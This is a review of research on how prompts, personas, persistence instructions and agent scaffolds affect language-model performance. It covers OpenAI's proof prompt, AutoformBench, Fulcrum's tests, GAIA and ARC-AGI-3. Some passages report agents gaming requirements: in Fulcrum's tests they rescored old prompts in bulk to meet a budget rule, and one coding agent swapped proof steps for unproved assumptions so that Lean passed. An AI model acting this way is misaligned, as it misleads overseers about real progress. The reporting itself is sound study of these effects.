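Assigning a role affects some older and smaller models more strongly. *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy* (Hu, Rostami and Thomason, 2026) tested six open-weight models. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in 57 subjects, accuracy was 71.6% without a role, 68.0% with a short expert description and 66.3% with a long one. But expert roles did improve qualities such as format and tone. *When Does Persona Prompting Actually Help?* (2026) reports a similar tradeoff in open-ended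 answers, which a model judged to be deeper but less clear. A role may therefore help with a referee report but not with a calculation.

*Principled Personas* (Luz de Araujo, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) tested nine open-weight models on 27 tasks. Giving a model an expert role mostly helped slightly or made no significant difference. Adding irrelevant details, such as the model's name or favourite colour, was riskier and lowered accuracy by almost 30 points in the worst case. Picking the worst result from a group of such details tends to exaggerate the drop, but chance alone can't explain one that large on tests with hundreds of questions.

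### Politeness, flattery and threats

Dobariya and Kumar (2026), in *Mind Your Tone*, asked four models 570 MMLU questions in seven tones, ten times each. The flattering prompts told the model that it was never wrong, and the threatening ones included "If you don't get this question right, I will destroy you".

| Model | Flattering | Neutral | Threatening | Gap between best and worst tone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
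| GPT-4o | 80.8% | 81.3% | 79.3% | 2.1 points |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 89.8% | 89.4% | 90.7% | 1.3 points |
| GPT-5-nano | 78.1% | 82.4% | 71.2% | 11.1 points |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 60.5% | 70.9% | 64.2% | 12.5 points |

Ordinary politeness changed no model's score by much more than 2 points from neutral. The large effects came from extreme prompts on the two smallest models, and nearly all were losses. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 1.3 points higher under threat, a statistically significant gain but too small to be of much practical use. Dobariya and Kumar didn't test promises of a reward. *Do Emotions in Prompts Matter?* (2026) reports that fixed emotional openings usually change average accuracy only slightly, and that the direction depends on the task and the model.

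### The single-prompt ceiling

A prompt can also contain knowledge that the model lacks. In *Less Is More*, Cázares (2026) spent five weeks testing how much this helps, using more than 40 prompts of 0 to 4,878 bytes. The task came from a competition about magmas, which are sets with a rule for combining two elements into one. The model must say whether every magma that obeys one algebraic law also obeys another.

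Rock-paper-scissors shows that commutativity does not imply associativity. Let $x * y$ be the winner of $x$ and $y$. This operation is commutative because the order of the players doesn't matter. But (rock ∗ paper) ∗ scissors is scissors, while rock ∗ (paper ∗ scissors) is rock. One counterexample like this is enough to prove that one law does not imply another, but proving that it does requires an argument that covers every magma (a set with a binary operation), including infinite ones. No general procedure can decide every case.

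Cázares's prompts were cheat sheets containing tables of small magmas to try as counterexamples, and rules for spotting laws so strong that only a one-element magma obeys them. On 400 hard problems, OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b scored 59.75% with no cheat sheet and 79.25% with the best one, which was 2,252 bytes long. The score with the longest cheat sheet was 54%, though on only 50 problems.

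Cázares calls this range of roughly 60–79% a ceiling because five weeks of work didn't reliably get past it, and suggests that a prompt can help a model apply mathematics it already knows but can't supply mathematics it doesn't know. Cázares also uses a more careful term, "saturation region", for the range in which improvements stop carrying over from one set of problems to another. Without help, the model answered "yes" too often, recognising 82.6% of the true implications but only 38.0% of the false ones. Many prompts mainly pushed it towards "no". With one, it recognised 88.5% of the false implications but only 50.0% of the true ones. Another rule, which did well on a set where 65% of the answers were "no", led it to wrongly reject 51% of the true implications on a balanced set.

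The cheat sheet that had scored 79.25% did worse than no cheat sheet on the competition's official test, while a simpler one that had scored 71.8% still helped. One would expect this after choosing among dozens of prompts on the same few hundred problems.

The ceiling is specific to the model. Cázares also tested Llama 3.3 70B and Gemma 4 31B, and Llama stopped recognising any true implications once the prompt exceeded about 2,000 bytes. None of the three models is a frontier model. The strongest model on the official benchmark scored 90.2% on the benchmark's hard problems without a cheat sheet, so much higher scores are possible on this task.

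### Saying what counts as success

In *A case study of evaluating AI agents on a neuroscience data-to-discovery pipeline*, Horstmann, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested coding agents on the data analysis of a fruit-fly laboratory, where scientists use light to control neurons and study how the flies move. The analysis has seven stages, from finding the flies in video to statistical tests, and some stages take a developer days to months to build. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.6 or GPT-5.4, and each made three attempts at every stage.

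While revising their prompts, Horstmann and colleagues noticed that agents given no success criteria tended to fall short of the standard that later stages needed. Once the prompts included a metric and a target value, the agents could check their own work against the data. The researchers don't report a controlled comparison of the same task with and without a target.

The agents also did better at the stage where they had a clear error measure than at the one where they had none. Three of the four agent setups reliably located 21 points on each fly's body, a stage that came with labelled examples and an error measure. When an agent had a measure like this, its last version was better than its first, and in 9 of 11 attempts it submitted the best version it had made. For tracking whole flies through a video, the agents had no labels or metric, and all 12 attempts failed. In six of the eight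 attempts that went through several versions, the agent submitted a version worse than its best, and in four it submitted one worse than its first. But tracking also requires telling flies apart when they overlap, so the lack of labels and a metric is probably only part of the reason.

Adding detail to a prompt can make it worse. Early prompts included the scientists' own choice of algorithm, which tied the agents to that method, and irrelevant details could distract the agents. Horstmann and colleagues recommend that several people review a prompt, including specialists in the field, who can spot assumptions that seem too obvious to write down. The prompt reviews also uncovered bugs in the scientists' reference code that peer review had missed.

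Agents didn't need everything explained. The prompt for one stage described the phases of a fly's step only in words, and in 10 of 12 attempts the agent worked out for itself that it should measure leg movement relative to the fly's body. A prompt probably needs to spell out the laboratory's own conventions and thresholds more than textbook biology.

Agents can also fail to follow a complete specification when it is part of a long prompt. When Horstmann and colleagues put the instructions for all seven stages into one prompt, nearly half of the model files that agents submitted for two of the stages broke the required format. Agents given the same format instructions for a single stage did not make these basic errors.

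### Reasoning models

Instructions about how to reason have lost most of their effect in models that reason before they answer. Ku (2026), in *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score*, gave eight such models 1,037 questions from the American law school admission test under three prompts: the question alone, the question with an expert role and a prescribed method, and the question with an instruction to reply with only a single letter. GPT-5 scored 98.8%, 98.6% and 98.6%, and the prompt made no significant difference for any model. The large models had little room to improve, but a bad prompt could still have lowered their scores. The two small models had more room, scoring around 60%, and their averages also moved by no more than 1.5 points. Requiring a single-letter answer does no harm because the model has already done its reasoning before it replies. When Ku switched the reasoning off in GPT-5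 and Claude Opus 4, accuracy fell by up to 8 points.

Expert roles also seem to do little for accuracy now. In Kassis's tests, they made little difference to Gemini 3.8 Flash, which was reasoning at a low effort setting. But Hu and colleagues found that two open models trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning did better on reasoning, coding and science questions when given any role, even one whose expertise didn't match the question. They think the extra text made the models reason for longer.

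Tone can still matter in small reasoning models, as the 11-point drop in GPT-5-nano shows. Instructions to persist on an open problem differ from tone because they can change how long a model works before it gives up. Missing success criteria remain a problem even for agents that run on Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. These models can reason about how a fly walks, but without those criteria they cannot determine how much error a particular laboratory will accept.

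## What do instructions about effort and feasibility change on open problems?

In July 2026 OpenAI published a proof of the cycle double cover conjecture, a well-known open problem in graph theory, along with the prompt that produced it. Most of the prompt is about how long to work, how to divide up the search and which kinds of answer are unacceptable, and little of it is about graphs. Experiments on other tasks suggest that instructions like these can change results a great deal, although simply telling a model to work harder often has no effect. Nobody appears to have tested which parts of OpenAI's prompt mattered.

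### The conjecture and its proof

A graph is a set of points (vertices) joined by lines (edges). A cycle is a route along the edges that returns to its starting point without passing through any other vertex twice. A bridge is an edge whose removal splits off part of the graph. The conjecture is that every graph without a bridge has a list of cycles in which each edge lies on exactly two. The outlines of a cube's six faces form such a list, because each edge borders two faces. Oum (2026) explains in *A proof of the cycle double cover conjecture by OpenAI* that bridges are excluded because no cycle can cross one and get back. Most news reports called the problem 50 years old, but Zhang (2026), in *Some Early Results by Tutte Regarding the Cycle Double Cover Conjecture*, cites a 1987 letter from the mathematician Bill Tutte that makes it at least 80.

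According to OpenAI's *A proof of the cycle double cover conjecture*, GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra produced the entire argument. The proof starts from two known results. The first is that it is enough to consider graphs with three edges at every vertex. The second, known since the 1970s, is that each edge of such a graph can be labeled with a nonzero string of three binary digits so that the three labels at any vertex add up to zero (adding digit by digit, with 1 + 1 = 0). If two of the labels at a vertex are $x$ and $y$, the third must be $x+y$.

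The new step replaces each label with a pair of strings. Pick any string $t$ for the vertex and give its three edges the pairs

$$\{t,\ t+x\}, \quad \{t+x,\ t+x+y\}, \quad \{t,\ t+x+y\}$$

Each string here appears exactly twice. So if this works at every vertex, the edges whose pairs contain a given string form separate cycles, and every edge lies on two cycles, one for each string in its pair. The difficulty is that each edge must get the same pair at both ends. Finding a suitable $t$ for every vertex means solving a system of linear equations, and the rest of the proof shows that a solution always exists.

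The proof takes two pages. Carmesin's *The cycle double cover theorem* confirms that it is correct and lists several independent versions in Lean, a language for proofs that a computer can check. The mathematician Thomas Bloom, quoted in The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra reportedly solves a 50-year-old math problem*, thinks people could have found the proof in the 1980s. He suspects that a human would have tried the natural labelling, seen it fail and moved on, while the AI kept trying small variations. He also traces the core ideas to a 1983 paper by Bermond, Jackson and Jaeger, which OpenAI's paper doesn't mention. If he is right, the problem needed existing theory and a lot of patience, so it was about as favourable a case for instructions about effort as one could find.

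### What each instruction guards against

OpenAI's *Prompt used for "A proof of the cycle double cover conjecture"* begins with definitions. They specify that two vertices may have several edges between them, that two such parallel edges count as a cycle, that the graph may be disconnected, and that the same cycle may appear more than once in the list of cycles. Without these definitions, a model could prove a slightly different statement and present it as a proof of the conjecture.

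A list of results that don't count follows the definitions. It includes proofs for special types of graph, covers in which some edges lie on more or fewer than two cycles, reductions to another unproved conjecture, and computer checks up to a fixed size. The literature on this conjecture is full of such partial results, including a proof for planar graphs, which can be drawn without crossing edges. A model trained on these papers could easily offer another partial result.

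OpenAI also told the model to assume that a complete proof exists, not to search the web to find out whether the problem was open, and not to answer that it is open. According to Scientific American, a basic language model given an unsolved problem either avoids it by calling it too hard or invents a nonsensical solution or citation. This may be partly because models underestimate their own abilities. In a comment that *Math used to be strangely hard for LLMs* reproduces, Dean Ball suggests that they do so because their training data contains so much about what ChatGPT could and couldn't do in 2023 and 2024. That is a guess, but it would explain why telling a capable model that a problem can be solved might help.

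The longest part of the prompt covers how to coordinate agents. The model could run up to 64 at once, whereas GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra coordinates four by default, according to a Scientific American report on a different problem. The lead agent had to start with a varied set of approaches and hide the current favourite from most of the other agents. It also had to keep a register of approaches, grouped by mathematical idea, and move agents away from any idea that attracted too many of them. If an approach depended on an unproved lemma (an intermediate result) as hard as the conjecture itself, the lead agent had to mark the approach as blocked until someone proposed a new mechanism.

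These measures are meant to keep 64 agents from all making the same mistake. By the pass@k formula, 64 independent agents with a 2% chance each would have about a 73% chance of at least one success. If they all pursued the same idea and succeeded or failed together, the chance would still be 2%.

OpenAI told other agents to attack every candidate proof and gave them a list of faults to look for, such as a closed route that repeats an edge and so isn't a cycle, a simplification that creates a bridge, or an argument that implicitly assumes a statement equivalent to the conjecture. The lead agent also had to reject status reports and any claim that an unproved step was "routine". These rules guard against proofs that only look convincing, which are a greater risk when the model isn't allowed to return without a proof.

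Finally, OpenAI forbade the model to return a partial result, a "best effort" summary or an explanation of why the problem is difficult, and told it to work for at least eight hours "before even thinking of returning or giving up". According to The Decoder, the run took just under an hour, so if the eight-hour demand had any effect, it was to discourage the model from stopping sooner. The prompt also contradicts itself. One instruction allows the model to report its strongest rigorous result and the remaining gap if no proof survives the checks, but a later one forbids this. The model found a proof, so it never had to choose between the two instructions.

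In *ChatGPT just proved another 50-year-old math conjecture* (Howlett, 2026), MIT mathematician Andrew Sutherland says that most of the prompt is there to get the model to put in the necessary effort. The prompt also contains some mathematics, including definitions and a list of eleven kinds of approach to explore. One of these is "flow formulations", which covers the successful approach, because labels that add up to zero at each vertex are a flow. But people had already used flows on this problem for decades, and the prompt contains no hint of replacing labels with pairs. The list of faults probably took more expertise to write, because its author had to know where attempted proofs of this conjecture tend to go wrong. Telling the model to look only for a proof was also a mathematical judgement, and it could have been wrong.

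### What one successful run leaves open

One success doesn't show how much the prompt helped. The model might have found the proof from the definitions and the statement alone, or it might fail nine times out of ten even with the full prompt. Finding out would require running the full prompt many times, then removing one part at a time and running each shorter version many times. OpenAI's two documents don't give the number of attempts behind this proof or any results for shorter prompts.

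The same gap affects later announcements. OpenAI solved ten more long-standing problems with an internal version of its next model, for less than $2,000 each. Willison (2026) points out that the company didn't say how many other problems it had spent $2,000 on without success. Repeating the original experiment is also getting harder, because a fair test needs a model trained before July 2026. A newer one may have been trained on the proof.

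Other mathematicians have reused the prompt on different problems. Ulyanov (2026), in *Graph Puzzles III.1*, proved Sabidussi's compatibility conjecture with GPT-5.6 Pro. The conjecture concerns a graph in which every vertex has at least four edges, and a closed tour that uses each edge exactly once. It states that the edges can be divided into cycles so that no cycle contains two consecutive edges of the tour. Ulyanov needed two rounds of a prompt similar to OpenAI's and a couple of extra hints. So the approach can work on a second problem and without the Ultra system, but the proof also relied on hints, and Ulyanov doesn't report trying a plainer prompt.

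*Frame Properties of Effective Stationary Sequences* (2026) describes a longer project in which researchers used OpenAI's prompt as a template, with five or six agents instead of 64, and got many correct proofs on consumer subscriptions. They also think explicit requests for subagents are becoming obsolete as models organise more of their own work. This is an impression from practice, but it fits the guidance for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, quoted in *claude fable 5 and mythos 5 capabilities*, that prompts written for earlier models are often too prescriptive. OpenAI's models have also attempted First Proof, a set of research-level mathematics problems, with only a short prompt.

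The closest thing to an ablation comes from *Albilich* (2026), which presents a different system, a scaffold for mathematical research with a component called the PhD advisor. On one problem, GPT-5.6 Sol found a proof in 6.8 hours of computing with the advisor switched on. With it switched off, the model had found no proof after 10.4 hours, when the researchers stopped the run. Each condition was run only once. If the advisor made no difference and every run had an even chance of success, this exact pattern would still occur a quarter of the time.

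### Assuming that the statement is true

OpenAI's assumption turned out to be correct, but the same instruction would have backfired on another problem. Earlier in 2026, an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture of Paul Erdős. In Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI's biggest math breakthrough yet*, the Harvard mathematician Melanie Matchett Wood says people had probably made so little progress on the conjecture because they believed it was true. If a prompt had ordered the model to assume the same, 64 agents would have searched for a proof that didn't exist.

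A simple calculation shows when the gamble pays. Let $q$ be the probability that a conjecture is true. With a neutral prompt, suppose the model finds a proof with probability $b$ if the conjecture is true and a disproof with probability $c$ if it is false. Suppose that the order to assume truth raises $b$ to $a$ and reduces $c$ to zero. The order then settles more problems only if

$$qa > qb + (1-q)c$$

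If telling a model to prove a conjecture raises its chance of proving a true one from 6% to 10%, but gives up a 6% chance of disproving a false one, the instruction helps only when the probability $q$ that the conjecture is true exceeds 0.6. Decades of partial results supported the cycle double cover conjecture, so OpenAI's bet on a proof was reasonable. The same bet may not be reasonable for a conjecture checked only on small cases.

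The calculation also leaves out wrong proofs. If the statement is false, a model that is not allowed to report failure can only return a wrong proof. The only safeguard is then the attacking agents, which run on the same model. A formal proof checker would be a much stronger safeguard.

A prompt can tell a model to persist without saying whether the conjecture is true. *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs* (2026), which tests models on randomly chosen conjectures, asks for a complete proof or an explicit counterexample. It tells the model to make a sustained attempt and not to stop because the problem is labelled open or the first approach fails. The model must also treat notes from its previous attempt as untrusted and not adopt their verdict. *OEIS Open* (2026), a test on conjectures about number sequences, also lets agents prove or disprove each one. Its agents write in Lean and can check their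 remaining time and tokens. An operator who wants the benefit of assuming an answer could run the problem twice, once assuming the statement is true and once assuming it is false, at double the cost.

### Refusing to let a model give up

The evidence about persistence is better for problems whose answers are known. *AutoformBench* (Arnal, Rammal and colleagues, 2026) gave nine models 341 theorems from advanced textbooks and lecture notes. Each agent had a budget of $200 per theorem to translate the written proof into Lean, which usually required building missing definitions and lemmas.

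In early trials, agents often declared a theorem unsolved after using very little of their budget, so Arnal and colleagues changed the scaffold. If an agent gave up before using 10% of its budget, the scaffold normally rejected the report and sent a message that began "You have not worked hard enough on this problem yet." The researchers also told the agent in this message that the problems were deliberately hard and that missing lemmas were no reason to stop.

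| Model | Runs sent back to work | Later solved | Total solved | Total if these runs had stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 13 | 12 | 281 | 269 |
| Opus 5 | 3 | 0 | 211 | 211 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 88 | 17 | 201 | 184 |
| Fable 5 | 2 | 0 | 181 | 181 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 198 | 39 | 180 | 141 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 199 | 41 | 179 | 138 |
| Kimi K3 | 84 | 3 | 165 | 162 |
| Sonnet 5 | 114 | 6 | 152 | 146 |
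| Opus 4.8 | 134 | 0 | 150 | 150 |

The agents went on to solve 118 (14%) of the 835 theorems they had tried to abandon, but the benefit depended heavily on the model. GPT-6 Astra rarely tried to give up early, and when it did, it nearly always went on to solve the theorem. Opus 4.8 tried to give up early on 134 theorems and solved none of them, so its reports of failure seem to have been accurate. Opus 5 and Fable 5 also solved none, but they tried to give up early only five times between them, which is too few to tell us much.

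Arnal and colleagues got the last column by cutting each run off where the agent first gave up. This is a fair estimate of what would have happened without the rule, because no agent had seen the message before that point. But they didn't test a neutral message such as "please continue", so the scolding may have helped only by giving the agent another chance to work. Of 1,369 unsuccessful runs, 1,327 stopped because the model gave up and 42 because the money ran out.

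These theorems were all true, and the agents already had the proofs. Lean would also have rejected a faulty proof. On an open conjecture without a proof checker, the same message could produce more wrong proofs as well as more correct ones.

### Efficiency and propensity

Fulcrum Research ran controlled tests of such instructions in June 2026, using tasks that weren't scientific. An agent had to write a prompt that would make another model produce poems that a hidden judge, also a model, would rate highly. The agent could learn the judge's preferences only by submitting poems for scoring, and each score used up one "label" from a fixed budget. The final result was the judge's rating of new poems produced with the agent's last prompt. Most of the tests used Claude Opus 4.6 as the agent.

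Fulcrum split performance into two parts. Efficiency is how much the score improves for each label the agent spends. Propensity is how much of its budget the agent spends before it stops. The total improvement is therefore

$$\text{improvement} = \text{average efficiency} \times \text{labels used}$$

Suppose one agent gains 2 points per thousand labels and stops after 3,000, while another gains 1 point per thousand and uses all 10,000. The second agent finishes ahead, 10 points to 6. An agent can gain too little per label or stop too early, either one without the other, and an instruction that improves one may harm the other.

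The most striking result came from a short note telling the agent that the task was learnable from feedback and that a nearly perfect prompt existed. With a budget of 1,000 labels, adding this note raised GPT-5.5's score from 0.133 to 0.412 on Fulcrum's normalised scale. It also helped Opus 4.6. Agents got more out of each label rather than using more labels. In the tests with 10,000 labels, agents given the note and some general advice on searching wrote about 1.3 times as many tokens and used fewer labels, so the gain in efficiency came partly from extra thinking between experiments.

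Besides encouragement, however, the note said that the best prompts score around 9 on the judge's scale and that a prompt scoring 4 is far from the best. An agent stuck at 4 would therefore know it had missed something big. Nobody working on an open conjecture has comparable information. Fulcrum also reported no test in which the claim was false, so its results don't show how much effort an agent would waste on an impossible target.

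Ordering agents to continue worked much worse. In one condition, the scaffold saved every submission and told the agent to work harder. In 13 of the 15 runs with a budget of 10,000 labels, the agent eventually declared that it had reached a plateau or exhausted its options. It then kept replying but stopped using labels, leaving more than half of the budget unused on average. In another condition, Fulcrum told agents that the final evaluation would unlock once they had used 95% of the budget. They complied by having the judge rescore old prompts in very large batches. Their measured propensity was almost perfect, but they learned little from the rescoring. An operator who orders a model to work for eight hours could similarly get work that fills the time without adding much.

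Restarting the agent worked better. When an agent submitted, the scaffold shut it down and started a new one in the same workspace, with the saved prompt, a summary from the previous agent and all the earlier evaluation files. This method and a similar one, which compressed the agent's conversation every 40,000 tokens, gave the highest scores. Combining restarts with the prompt about feasibility and searching roughly doubled the score of an ordinary run at every budget.

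Restarts helped even when agents were already using nearly all their labels. Fulcrum divided a budget of 1,000 labels into five stages of 200 and started a new agent for each. These agents wrote about 2.4 times as many tokens as agents with the same prompt and no restarts, and scored higher. A long conversation full of failed attempts seems to make a model think less about each new attempt, although the experiment doesn't establish why.

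Fulcrum tried two methods that resemble parts of OpenAI's prompt, a manager agent that assigned budgets to subagents and a long instruction to really try, and neither brought any improvement. This doesn't refute OpenAI's approach, since Fulcrum put limited effort into both and writing a poem is very different from working on a conjecture. An agent writing poems can see from the judge's score after every attempt whether it is getting closer, but an agent attempting a proof may learn nothing about the 64th approach from 63 failed ones.

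On work closer to science, models still tend to settle on an approach too early. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026), Epoch AI tested recent models on tasks from its own research and found that they reused existing ideas and relied on their first attempts. OpenAI's instruction to keep several incompatible approaches alive addresses this weakness. A researcher without 64 agents can do something similar by opening several new conversations and asking for a different approach in each.

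## How much does a scaffold add to a model's score?

Changing the scaffold around a fixed model can shift its score by almost nothing or by more than 30 points. The largest effects seem to come from scaffolds that leave out something the model needs, such as a convenient search tool or a record of its own earlier reasoning. Splitting the work among several copies of a model helps some models and harms others.

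### Three scaffolds on one small task

Suppose a chemist gives a model a spreadsheet of reaction rates at several temperatures and asks for the activation energy $E_a$, the energy barrier of the reaction. The rate constant $k$ depends on temperature $T$ through

$$\ln k = \ln A - \frac{E_a}{RT}$$

where $A$ and $R$ are constants, so the slope of $\ln k$ against $1/T$ gives the answer. The formula needs temperatures in kelvin, but the spreadsheet has them in Celsius under the heading "T". If the true barrier is 50 kJ/mol and the model uses the readings at 25 and 45 degrees without converting them, it gets about 0.6 kJ/mol.

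The simplest scaffold is ReAct, a single loop in which the model writes down a thought, calls a tool and reads the result. For example, when the model opens a data file and sees temperatures from 25 to 45, it may realise that they are in Celsius. If it doesn't, the loop has no step that makes it check again.

In a planner-then-executor scaffold, the model first writes a plan without tools, such as "load the file, fit a line and multiply the slope by $-R$". The same model then receives the plan in a fresh prompt, this time with tools. The plan keeps the work in order, but the model wrote it without reading the file, so it will include the conversion only if the model predicted the problem.

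In a scaffold with a planner, an actor and a rater, the planner splits the task into parts, the actor uses tools to do each part, and the rater accepts the result or sends it back. If the model has learned that activation energies are usually tens of kJ/mol, the rater will reject a value of 0.6 kJ/mol. But the same model plays all three roles, so an error it can't detect may get past the rater too.

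### A prover and a verifier

*Mathematics with large language models as provers and verifiers* (Le Duc and Liberti, 2025) describes a scaffold in which one copy of GPT-5 writes a proof. Two more copies examine it in turn and list any logical flaws, without suggesting repairs. If they reject the proof, a new prover receives the theorem, the failed proof and the objections, and the process repeats for up to 15 rounds. The scaffold uses each copy only once, partly so that old attempts don't stop a prover from exploring new ideas.

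Once the verifiers accept a proof, the prover translates it into Lean, a proof-checking language. A person then confirms that the Lean version states the same theorem, because Lean would also accept a valid proof of the wrong statement. The translation was slow because GPT-5 was poor at writing Lean, so people had to write much of the code.

The system solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. These took 9, 7, 3, 6 and 5 rounds, so the verifiers rejected the first attempt at each. The prompts also contained some mathematics supplied by people, including rules for plane geometry that led the system to solve one problem with complex numbers.

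Le Duc and Liberti also ran the system on 66 published conjectures about cyclic numbers. A number $n$ is cyclic if it has no common factor, apart from 1, with $\varphi(n)$, the count of smaller positive integers that share no factor with $n$ apart from 1. For example, 15 is cyclic because $\varphi(15) = 8$, and 6 is not because $\varphi(6) = 2$. The system produced a proof or refutation for 20 conjectures, 15 of which had been open. The verifiers accepted six of the 20 in the first round.

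However, Le Duc and Liberti warned in November 2025 that nobody should treat any of these proofs as correct yet. They judged two of the 20 wrong, and specialists had already rejected some that they had thought were correct. One of the two had passed the Lean check, which can happen because they had at first let OpenAI's coding agent replace any step it could find on the web with an unproved assumption, and Lean doesn't check assumptions.

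Looping until a verifier says yes also makes errors more likely to get through. Suppose the prover can't solve a problem and writes a wrong proof every round, and the verifiers miss the error 5% of the time. If the rounds are independent, the chance that they accept a wrong proof within 15 rounds is

$$1 - 0.95^{15} \approx 54\%$$

The more rounds a system needed, the less its verifiers' final approval is worth.

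### A direct comparison of three scaffolds

*Scaffold Effects on GAIA* compares three scaffolds, ReAct, planner-then-executor and planner-actor-rater, on GAIA, a set of general-assistant questions that require web browsing, file reading and multi-step reasoning. Starace used 53 questions from Level 1 and 86 harder ones from Level 2. Five models each attempted every question three times with each scaffold. Starace preregistered the experiment, publishing the predictions and analysis plan before collecting the data.

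The table shows the gap, in percentage points, between each model's scores with its best and worst scaffolds. The first two columns of figures exclude runs that stopped because of a software error on the provider's side.

| Model | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 2, counting failed runs as wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 25 | 26 | 20 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 13 | 22 | 10 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 3 | 28 | 14 |
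| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 6 | 17 | 17 |
| GPT-5.5 | 4 | 6 | 6 |

On Level 2, Opus scored 56% with ReAct and 84% with the planner, actor and rater. These scores leave out runs affected by an error that occurred when Anthropic's service reported a problem fetching a web page in a form that the client software couldn't read. The error affected only the Claude models, mostly when they were using the two more structured scaffolds. Questions that depend on web pages that are hard to fetch may well be harder than average, and if so, leaving out these runs inflates the structured scaffolds' scores. The true gap for Opus is probably between 14 and 28 points.

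Starace predicted that stronger models would depend less on the scaffold. With failed runs left out, this was true of the three Claude models on Level 1, where the gap between the best and worst scores shrank from 25 points for Haiku to 3 for Opus. On Level 2, however, Opus had the largest gap of all. The gap for GPT-5.5 is hard to distinguish from chance. Starace notes that its confidence interval lies just above zero, but this is weak evidence of a real difference because the gap can't be negative.

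Another prediction was that planning ahead would help with questions that come with documents. This held for only one of the ten combinations of model and level, and the benefit there disappeared when Starace left out the failed runs. The test was weak because only 16 questions had documents, and some models got nearly all or very few of them right.

The experiment's biggest problem is that the scaffolds had different tools. ReAct had a web browser that the model had to operate page by page, while the other two had a search tool and a text editor. In Starace's regression, with failed runs excluded, Opus's odds of a right answer were about 3.3 times as high with the planner, actor and rater as with ReAct, and 3.6 times as high with the planner and executor. Two different ways of dividing the work gave almost the same gain, as we'd expect if the gain came mostly from the tools. Models made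 22 tool calls per Level 2 question with ReAct, compared with 9 and 6 with the other two, perhaps because browsing takes more steps than searching.

The two structured scaffolds shared the same tools, so comparing them better isolates the effect of structure. Gemini scored 86% on Level 2 with the planner and executor but 75% with the planner, actor and rater. Haiku's lowest Level 1 score, 23%, came with the planner and executor. How a scaffold divides the work can therefore affect scores considerably, but the best arrangement for one model may not suit another.

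More structured scaffolds did not always cost more. Gemini with the planner and executor was the most accurate combination on Level 2 and also the cheapest, at $0.23 per correct answer, compared with $1.20 for Sonnet with the planner, actor and rater.

Starace had planned to leave the models' built-in reasoning on but switched it off because the costs were unpredictable. A model that reasons before acting may already do some of what a separate planner does, so the gaps could be smaller in ordinary use. GAIA also tests office-style research more than science. Finding a fact on a website requires little of the hypothesis testing that chemists and biologists do.

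### Agents in simulated laboratories

Experiments on scientific tasks found a much smaller effect. In *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*, Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues (2026) ran agents more than 25,000 times in eight domains. Four domains mainly require carrying out a procedure: molecular simulation, building models of surfaces, predicting properties with machine learning, and operating an atomic force microscope. Three require forming and testing hypotheses: working out a molecule's structure from its spectra, identifying the ions in a solution, and inferring how a hidden circuit is wired. The eighth, planning how to synthesise a molecule, falls in between.

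GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b each ran in two scaffolds, ReAct and a structured tool-calling scaffold. Both put a single model in a loop with tools.

To separate the causes of success, Ríos-García and colleagues first gave the models diagnostic questions about each domain. They used item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates a test-taker's ability and each question's difficulty at the same time. In its simplest form, the probability that a model of ability $\theta$ correctly answers a question of difficulty $b$ is

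$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta-b)}}$$

They then fitted a statistical model that predicted success on the real tasks from these abilities, the task and the scaffold. Reasoning ability accounted for 41.4% of the explained variance, the domain and breadth of the task for 30.1%, and the scaffold for 1.5%.

Ríos-García and colleagues also gave the agents much stronger help by pasting part of a successful earlier run into the conversation. In machine-learning tasks, one or two good steps were enough to improve on the baseline. In identifying molecules and ions and in planning syntheses, the agents improved only when they received nearly the whole solution. The team concludes that scaffold engineering alone can't repair weak scientific reasoning. That seems plausible for the models they tested, but they tried only two similar loops and no arrangement with a separate critic, which is a narrow basis for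 a claim about scaffolds in general.

### Why both results can be right

A scaffold's share of the variance isn't the number of points it adds. Suppose switching scaffolds changes every model's score by 10 points, so that each score lies 5 points above or below that model's average. The variance due to the scaffold is then $5^2 = 25$. If three models average 20%, 50% and 80%, the variance between them is 600, and the scaffold accounts for

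$$\frac{25}{25+600} = 4\%$$

of the total. If the models average 60%, 65% and 70%, the variance between them is only about 17 and the scaffold's share rises to 60%, although it still changes each score by 10 points. Ríos-García and colleagues compared GPT-4o, from 2024, with much more capable models, which makes the model's share larger.

Starace's headline figure is the largest gap among ten combinations of model and level, whereas a variance share averages over all of them. If an arrangement helps one model and hurts another, as the planner and executor did with Gemini and Haiku, its average effect can be close to zero even though the choice matters to users of either model.

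The scaffolds also differed more in Starace's experiment. Ríos-García and colleagues compared two single loops and standardised the tools, whereas Starace changed the division of labour and, for ReAct, the tools. METR found no significant differences between its own scaffolds and Claude Code or Codex, which also fits this explanation. Replacing one competent scaffold with another can have little effect, but a model that lacks a tool or information it needs may do far worse.

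### How a scaffold changed the ranking on ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar puzzle games without instructions. A model has to discover the rules and the goal by playing, and its score depends on how many actions it needs compared with people. The games aren't scientific tasks, but working out an unknown system by acting on it resembles experimentation.

In July 2026 GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public ARC-AGI-3 games. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes this to the official scaffold, which discarded the model's private reasoning after every action. The model could see its past moves and brief notes but not the reasoning behind them, so it had to work the game out again each turn. The scaffold also deleted the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. OpenAI kept the reasoning and replaced deletion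 with compaction, which summarises a long conversation so that the model can continue. The score rose to 38.3%, and the model wrote about a sixth as many tokens.

The Decoder reported this as a claim to have overtaken Claude Opus 5, which had scored 30.2%. But OpenAI used the public games and its own scaffold, while Opus 5's score came from the official leaderboard. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% on that leaderboard and 13.3% on the public games with the official scaffold, so the public games are probably easier for it.

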